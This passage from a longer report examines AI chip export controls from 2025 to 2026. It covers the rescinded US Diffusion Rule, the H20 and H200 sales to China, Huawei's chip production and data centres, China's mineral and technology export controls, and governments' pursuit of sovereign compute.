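"National" approval was open to companies from the middle group too, but it covered one country at a time. The White House put the limit for each approved company at 320,000 advanced chips over two years. An approved Indian or Emirati company could have bought six times as many chips as its country's cap allowed for all unapproved buyers combined.

Both kinds of approval came with strict conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists checks on ownership, staff and suppliers, and protection against hackers at the level the US government demands for its own sensitive data. For a country with serious ambitions in AI, Washington's power to approve or refuse that country's companies mattered more than the cap of 50,000 chips, which got most of the attention.

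### The control on model weights

A trained model is much easier to move than the chips that trained it. Its parameters, also called weights, fit on a hard drive even if there are a trillion of them, and anyone who copies them gets the result of months of work by tens of thousands of chips. BIS therefore added a second control, on the weights.

The control on model weights applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about twice what the most advanced models had used by then, according to Perkins Coie, so it affected no existing model. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, though companies from the allied group could have stored them outside the embargoed countries if they met the security standards. Another foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips.

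BIS exempted open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open one, since restricting a model achieves little when an equally good one is free. This threshold would have risen as open models improved. A closed model made by further training an open one was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

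### What its authors wanted

The White House gave two conflicting aims for the rule. It wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", which meant selling chips widely, and it wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and away from China, which meant limiting sales. To serve both aims, the rule let small buyers and trusted operators have nearly all the chips they wanted, while its cap limited large clusters run by unvetted companies.

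The caps also addressed smuggling, because limiting how many chips enter a country limits how many can be smuggled out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* describes the rule as the culmination of several years of revisions to controls that smugglers and front companies kept evading. The think tank also saw the rule as an incentive for companies in the middle group to cut ties with Chinese suppliers, which they would have to do to get chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) calls it one of the Biden administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies.

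### The objections

The list of close allies left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece. The European Commission voiced concern the day the restrictions were announced, and argued that letting the whole EU buy advanced AI chips without limits was in America's own economic and security interest. India, Israel and Switzerland were also in the middle group. *Computational Resource Control*, from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, pointed out that the rule put Singapore, a trusted partner of the United States, in the same category as Yemen.

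Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule at once, and Microsoft, which was well placed to win universal approval, asked the new administration in February to drop the caps on the middle group. They argued on commercial grounds that customers who can't be sure of getting American chips will plan around them. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) made a similar political argument, predicting that a two-tier order would probably fail and might produce the opposite of its intended effect. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expected countries in the middle group to turn to open models, supplied mainly by China. It also rejected the defence that the caps would affect only a handful of countries. Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore also had large plans.

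The strength of these warnings depends on what China could have sold instead. China had few chips to offer. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China's production of advanced AI chips in 2025 would reach only 1–4% of American production, and Chinese buyers wanted all of it. A Malaysian company that was refused H100s would have waited or paid more, but it would not have found a Huawei cluster of the same size. The warnings are stronger for open models, because China can supply any number of copies at no cost. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned BIS that the control on model weights would deprive American developers of data, because they learn from how people around the world use their models.

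### May 2025: a rule that nobody enforced

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) described the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the official reasons in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which said that the requirements would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his enforcement officers to ignore the rule and promised to share American technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

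BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. It warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models, and advised them on how to spot diversion. The controls on China therefore stayed in place and in one respect became stricter.

Kessler also promised a replacement, but for a long time BIS neither published one nor formally withdrew the old rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in January 2026 that the text was still in the export regulations, and BIS removed it only that November. Until then, exporters had to rely on a press release for permission to disregard a rule that was formally still in force. After press reports that the caps might return, the Commerce Department confirmed it was working on new export rules but denied that it was reviving Biden's, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department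 confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

Without a general rule, the administration negotiated country by country, starting with the Gulf states, which Trump visited that same week.

### Build at home

On his second day in office, Trump appeared with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion of private money on American data centres over four years. The government contributed mostly by removing obstacles. By September 2025 the partners had chosen sites for nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity, beginning with Abilene in Texas.

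In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, also called the AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 measures. In an executive order signed the same day, Trump told federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A site of that size can run roughly 75,000 H100s. Agencies were to exempt such projects from lengthy environmental reviews where the law allowed, and to offer federal land for them. The order could do less about local planning permission or the wait for a grid connection, because states, towns and power companies mostly control those.

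In August the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American company that makes advanced processors in its own factories. Little of the $8.9 billion it paid was new money. About $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces. Under Biden, the grants supported factories in America, and companies that met their targets kept the money without giving up shares. The new deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder while it was also setting the rules for the chip industry.

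### Sell abroad

The Action Plan justified selling abroad much as critics of the Diffusion Rule might have, arguing that if the United States did not meet foreign demand for AI, other countries would turn to its rivals. In a second executive order that July, Trump set up a programme to export "full-stack" packages. A group of companies would offer a foreign customer chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and finished applications for places such as hospitals or schools. Federal agencies could support their preferred packages with loans, guarantees and investment. The companies still needed export licences for the chips.

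Kennedy (2026) makes the case for such a programme in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, arguing that power goes to whoever's systems the world adopts, so a country can build the best models and still lose. Biden's officials had also wanted American systems to become the world's standard, but they worried more that chips would leak to China from countries that bought too many, while Trump's worried more that customers would go elsewhere if they couldn't buy enough.

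In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its founding declaration alongside the United States, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. The declaration doesn't bind its members to anything specific. A year earlier, the Diffusion Rule had put Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates in the middle group. The United States now gave more weight to their money, ports and engineers than to the risk that their chips would be diverted.

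### The race as an argument against regulation

Officials also cited the competition with China to argue against regulating AI at home. They argued that whoever leads in AI will gain a lasting economic and military advantage, and that rules would slow American developers down while China kept going. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, which its supporters defended partly by arguing that 50 sets of rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

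The administration then pursued the same goal without Congress. The Action Plan advised agencies to direct AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He justified it by saying that the country was in a race with adversaries and that companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. One law at issue was California's, passed that September. It requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Diffusion Rule, to publish their safety plans.

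Some critics doubted that there was a single race to win. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry care less about reaching human-level AI first than about efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in robots and factories. If so, an American law that delayed the most advanced models by a few months would not make China the winner. Kennedy's account of the contest also gives little support to deregulation, because he counts reliability among the things that win customers, and some rules may make products more reliable.

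The third step, that China would race ahead unregulated, is the weakest. Chinese companies have had to register public generative AI services with the authorities since 2023 and label AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules serve censorship as well as safety, but companies still bear the cost of complying. The first two steps are harder to dismiss, because compliance takes time and money and a long lead in AI may well bring military benefits. But publishing a safety plan costs a company with billions in revenue very little. The lead in computing power depends on chips, and the administration was about to sell more of them to China.

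### The H20: stopped, then allowed for a fee

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to fit a gap in the 2023 limits, and the licence requirement closed that gap. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and orders.

Three months later the administration changed its mind. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* attributes the reversal to intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had visited both the White House and Beijing. AMD got permission to resume sales of a similar chip, the MI308. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers addicted to American technology. The chip industry had long made roughly the same argument, that a ban only creates customers for Huawei.

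In August the US government set an unusual condition, requiring Nvidia and AMD to pay it 15% of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers quickly pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control law of 2018 forbids charging for licence applications. Another objection was that a licence is supposed to depend on whether a sale endangers national security, and a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army.

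The US government collected little from Nvidia's H20 sales. They came to about $50 million in the three months to October 2025, because Chinese officials were by then discouraging companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 rule of 15 January 2026

Nvidia next wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation. Trump refused in November 2025, but on 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, if the US government received 25% of the sales revenue. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than six times the H20's.

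BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application without a default answer, for chips that stay below two limits:

- a TPP of 21,000; and
- a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

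The second limit was new, as BIS had not restricted memory speed in 2022 or 2023, which made the H20 possible. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,920 (2,615 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, multiplied by 8) and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

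An exporter also had to satisfy BIS that China's total purchases of a chip, measured in TPP, would not exceed half of what American customers had received of the same chip since it went on sale. The exporter had to certify that Chinese orders would not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers needed.

Case-by-case review covered only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Nvidia therefore had to bring them to the United States first, where an independent American laboratory tested samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips were no faster than the application stated. The chips were also subject to a 25% tariff on advanced chips imported for re-export, which Trump had imposed the day before the rule took effect. Baker McKenzie observes that the rule and the tariff together carried out the December announcement. The government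 collected its share as an import duty, which avoided the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

The last set of conditions concerned the customer. Military and intelligence users and companies on the Entity List could not receive or rent the chips. A Chinese cloud company had to explain how it checked its own customers, list the customers from China and seven other places who would use the chips remotely, and describe the site's physical security. It also had to promise not to pass on models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

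### The case against the sales

A month before the rule, Khan and colleagues had estimated that, without American exports or smuggling, the United States would add between 21 and 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how many chips China would buy and how far developers use the 4-bit calculations that only the newer Blackwell chips can do. Chinese companies would pay about 50% more than American ones for a training cluster of equal power, but their government could subsidise the extra cost. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027.

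Khan and colleagues also answered Lutnick's argument. They argued that Huawei could sell every chip it made whether or not Nvidia was in the market, and that the Chinese government would guarantee it customers. They concluded that American sales would add to China's computing power without holding Huawei back.

Despite these conditions, *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, called the rule "strategically incoherent" because it would block nearly every sale if officials applied it strictly and prevent none of the harm if they applied it loosely. Memory was so scarce that no exporter could honestly certify that Chinese orders would not reduce supply for American ones, and BIS would struggle to disprove such a certification. The most likely buyers included Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

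The volume limit was also generous. The Council estimated American purchases of the H200 at around 2 million, which would let China buy 1 million, and perhaps another million H100s. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, put the limit at 900,000 and cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. On those figures, sales up to the limit would have more than tripled the computing power that China could add that year.

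The Council worried most about precedent. If officials applied the same formula to Blackwell chips a year later, China could buy 2.5 million of them. This would amount to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022, with China always allowed to buy the generation before the newest.

### How many chips arrived

For six months, almost no H200s reached China. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told a congressional committee that "very few" had gone there and called the quantity "trivial". By then his department had approved about ten Chinese buyers (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

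The Chinese government was now the main obstacle to sales. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, although each had American permission to buy up to 100,000. Regulators wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, and told companies they could send them to Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so both governments could accept it as a destination. But the city lacks the electricity to run that many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

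Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. That is less than $890 million. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data centre revenue for that quarter, which was $107.6 billion.

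On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would no longer ship these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, as Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the halt cast doubt on the whole licensing arrangement between Washington and Beijing.

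Nvidia has not said how many chips it delivered. At prices of $25,000 to $40,000 each, the two quarters' revenue would represent about 60,000 to 130,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the million that the Council on Foreign Relations had calculated the rule would allow.

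## China's response, 2022–2026: its own chips, minerals and export rules

China's government had tried to replace foreign chips long before the American export controls of October 2022. After them, it spent more and pushed Chinese companies harder to buy from domestic suppliers. By 2026 it was financing chip factories, steering buyers away from Nvidia and building many data centres in inland regions. It had also introduced its own export controls on AI technology and on minerals that American factories need.

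### State money and pressure on buyers

Much of the money comes through a national investment fund that buys stakes in chip companies. Its third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, according to AZR (2026), an online tracker of the Chinese industry. That is about $48 billion, close to the $52 billion of the American CHIPS Act. In its October 2025 proposals for the five-year plan to 2030, the Communist Party promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, but set no target for the number or quality of chips. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 does set a target for demand, which is for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 90% by 2030.

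Officials also pressured buyers. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. By September they were advising companies to avoid both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, as GuruFocus reported. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the three months to July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Washington had blocked the chip for most of that time. The very low sales in the following quarter are better evidence of Chinese pressure. In November 2025 Reuters reported that data centres built with state money were now required to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

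This policy leaves China with less computing power, at least for now. Huawei cannot meet demand at home and has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Yet by August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 20,000 of the 200,000 H200s that Washington would have let them buy. The other 180,000 would have equalled a fifth of Huawei's output for the year. In return, Chinese chipmakers get customers who can't easily switch to Nvidia.

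### What Huawei makes

Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At 4 bits it reaches 2 quadrillion, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. These figures come from Epoch AI, whose study of Huawei's plans is the most detailed public estimate of Chinese production. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the Ascend 950 provides less than a third as many 4-bit operations per dollar as the B300, but the same memory speed per dollar.

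Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported the same number as Huawei's own expectation. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, each with roughly seven times the computing power:

1.5 million Ascend chips ≈ 0.88 million H100 equivalents

5.9 million Nvidia chips ≈ 23 million H100 equivalents

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the top of the range Epoch AI considers likely. The Council on Foreign Relations separately estimated 4% for 2026, down from 5% in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, in which case other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, would add about a quarter to Huawei's total.

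The gap is very large, but Huawei is doing better than some analysts expected. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, one estimate put Huawei's output for the year at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, less than half of Epoch AI's later figure. In September Huawei also presented a faster timetable for its next chips, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

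### Processors without the best machines

SMIC now makes most of Huawei's processors, still without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips.

One defect can ruin a processor, so large processors fail more often than small ones. In an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only about 18% of processors measuring 665 square millimetres would work, and about 35% of those measuring 400. Huawei used two of the 665-square-millimetre processors in its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and two of the 400-square-millimetre size in the Ascend 950. It could use the larger ones partly because TSMC had made many of them. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500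 million worth of TSMC's wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, through another company, Sophgo.

SMIC's low yields raise costs, but its capacity is not Huawei's main constraint. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. In SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 a month.

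### The shortage of memory

HBM is much scarcer. Before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it abroad, and Huawei has relied heavily on that stock since. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best.

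The shortage determines which chips Huawei can build. Epoch AI divides its production for 2026 as follows.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without stacks, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

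Only 16% of the chips contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled memory is little more than a guess, because it is based on unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors.

Huawei designed the two versions of the 950 around the HBM shortage. The 950PR is meant for processing questions, which takes mostly arithmetic, so it uses memory that CXMT can produce in bulk and that reads 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers and reads 4 terabytes per second, more than an H100. This split lets Huawei sell twice as many chips as it otherwise could, but half of them are poor at generating long answers.

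Packaging is a smaller problem. Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import most of the machines they need. Huawei wants to use this skill to make up for SMIC's older process, first by putting more silicon into each package and later by stacking processors. Yield is again the difficulty, because a large package contains several processors and memory stacks, and one bad connection can waste them all.

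### Inland data centres and giant clusters

Since 2022 a national programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has directed data centres to eight regions, among them Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheap. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives China's AI capacity in June 2025 as 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

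SemiAnalysis argues that plentiful power also lets Chinese engineers link more chips together and accept the extra consumption. Since 2011, China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, mostly by optical cable, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. Each 910C has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, yet the whole system has almost twice the computing power of the Nvidia rack, according to Global Neighbours. Alibaba and Baidu have presented similar systems with 128 and 256 chips.

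Larger groups of chips are harder to use well. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, connects 8,192 chips, too many for each to have a full-speed path to every other. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system, and data moving between pods shares links. The system works well if programmers can keep the chips that exchange the most data close together. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge how much the system slows down when they can't.

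### Horinger

One of the programme's sites is Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. AI servers give off a lot of heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof indicates how much power the building can use. They found four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three appeared to be running, because the images showed blurred fans and water vapour. From Huawei's sales figures, they concluded that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

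That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two weeks after their article, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Horinger's fourth building should bring it back to 7% by the end of December. All the 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 equal about 690,000 H100s, less than half the capacity of Colossus 2.

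Cottier and Bye reviewed other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to equal or slightly exceed Horinger. But James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer on the US Entity List, had finished a site with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on by July. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would equal about 480,000 H100s, six times Horinger's total. Either the working part was small or Cottier and Bye missed the site.

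### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's computing equipment 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. An Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 135 kilowatts and equals about 180 H100s. The two compare as follows:

Horinger: 170,000,000 watts ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent

Nvidia rack: 135,000 watts ÷ 180 = 750 watts per H100 equivalent

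Horinger therefore uses nearly three times as much power for the same arithmetic. China could supply that power. At Horinger's efficiency, it would need about 48 gigawatts to match the computing capacity of all the chips Nvidia makes in 2026, or 4% of China's average electricity use in 2025.

Electricity prices also matter little. At 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, Horinger's servers use about $1,100 of electricity a year per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100 equivalent, so halving the power bill would save the owner less than 1% of the investment each year.

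Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run and allows larger clusters, but China runs out of chips long before it runs out of power. Matching Nvidia's output for 2026 would take about 30 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Huawei will make 1.5 million chips of all kinds, which need only 2 or 3 gigawatts.

The newer Ascend chips may be no more power-efficient than the older ones. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger, with about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs, to add 37,000 H100 equivalents and 135 megawatts in 2028, or more than 3,600 watts per H100 equivalent. Part of the increase over the 910C is due to the counting method, because Epoch AI rates the 910C at 16 bits, where it compares better with an H100. The count also excludes memory. The 950DT needs about 440 watts for each terabyte per second of memory speed, compared with about 230 for Nvidia's B300, so the Chinese chip's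 disadvantage is much smaller when generating answers.

### DeepSeek's service on Ascend chips

Chinese chips have performed best at running models. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling heavy customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that, in a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin and then received about 138 tokens per second.

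Caching, which lets the chips reuse stored results when a request repeats text the system has seen before, accounts for much of the short wait. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the text was reused, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 tokens of an average 98,440-token request afresh. Each chip took in 929,600 tokens per second including reused text and 26,030 excluding it. The figures show that a large commercial service can run on Chinese chips, but they can't be used to compare those chips with Nvidia's because DeepSeek did not report a test of both on the same traffic.

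Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call its ecosystem "already mature". They say Huawei and DeepSeek each supply what the other lacks, since DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to test and improve its chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. It points out that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia because even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run.

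Both views can be right, because training puts much heavier demands on the software and the links between chips than serving a finished model does. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is accurate, training on Chinese chips already works at considerable scale. But Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

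### Minerals as leverage

China has also used its hold on mineral supplies. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, and it added antimony a year later. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China's Commerce Ministry went further with Announcement No. 46. The first clause banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The second banned, in principle, dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and ordered stricter checks on graphite (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

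In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, a shortage of magnets stopped a Ford plant in Chicago. In October, China announced a broader rule that would have covered many foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Like the American foreign direct product rule, it applied one country's law to factories in another. China suspended the rule after Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, and soon afterwards suspended the second clause of Announcement No. 46 for a year.

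A mineral ban affects buyers sooner than a chip ban, because factories use up their gallium or magnets and have to buy more. But it is no easier to enforce. Reuters found in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after China's ban, much as Nvidia chips have reached China through other countries.

The suspension of the ban was due to end on 27 November 2026. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. American officials were already complaining that magnets arrived too slowly. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. China could have restored the ban by letting the suspension expire.

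On 24 November 2026, days after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports to 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), which also quoted a Chinese researcher who called the extension a sign of goodwill. The extension was for only two months, whereas the original suspension was for a year. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that analysts linked the new date to the timing of the trade truce. The two presidents plan to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), and the short extension means China can still threaten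 to reinstate the ban soon.

### The draft list of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26.

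The draft ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key national infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also lists methods for designing AI chips whose parts are placed side by side on a shared base or stacked. Huawei hopes to use this kind of packaging to overcome its manufacturing disadvantage.

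The exemptions matter more for most commercial AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing restricted models on servers abroad, but foreign customers could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, which said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

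The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that officials also cited the danger of misuse. The exemptions also fit a commercial aim, because they protect online services and open models, the two ways Chinese developers reach most foreign users. The burden would fall mainly on companies that want to run unpublished models in foreign data centres. They might need Beijing's permission to send the model abroad, and the data centre's owner might need Washington's permission to supply the computing power.

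## 2024–2026: other governments seek computing power they control

Most countries have no company comparable to Nvidia or Huawei, and their ministries, banks and hospitals run largely on foreign clouds. Between 2024 and 2026 many governments began to pay for "sovereign compute", computing capacity that a government regards as under its own legal and practical control. Nearly all of the resulting projects rely on American chips. The European Union offered funding for seven large sites, the Gulf states traded capital and energy for American chips, and India, Japan and South Korea subsidised domestic operators.

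Other governments had seen that the United States could limit their access to AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have capped Poland at about 50,000 H100s over three years, while neighbouring Germany would have had no cap. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but it could impose new limits.

A provider can also switch off a service. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, to apply new EU sanctions on the company. No Indian authority had ordered the cutoff. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. In May 2025 the press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

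### The CLOUD Act

Foreign courts may also be able to reach a cloud customer's data. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The case reached the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.

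Under the act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. Investigators still need a warrant or another court order, and to get the content of messages they normally have to show probable cause of a crime. A European company that does enough business in the United States can fall under the act too.

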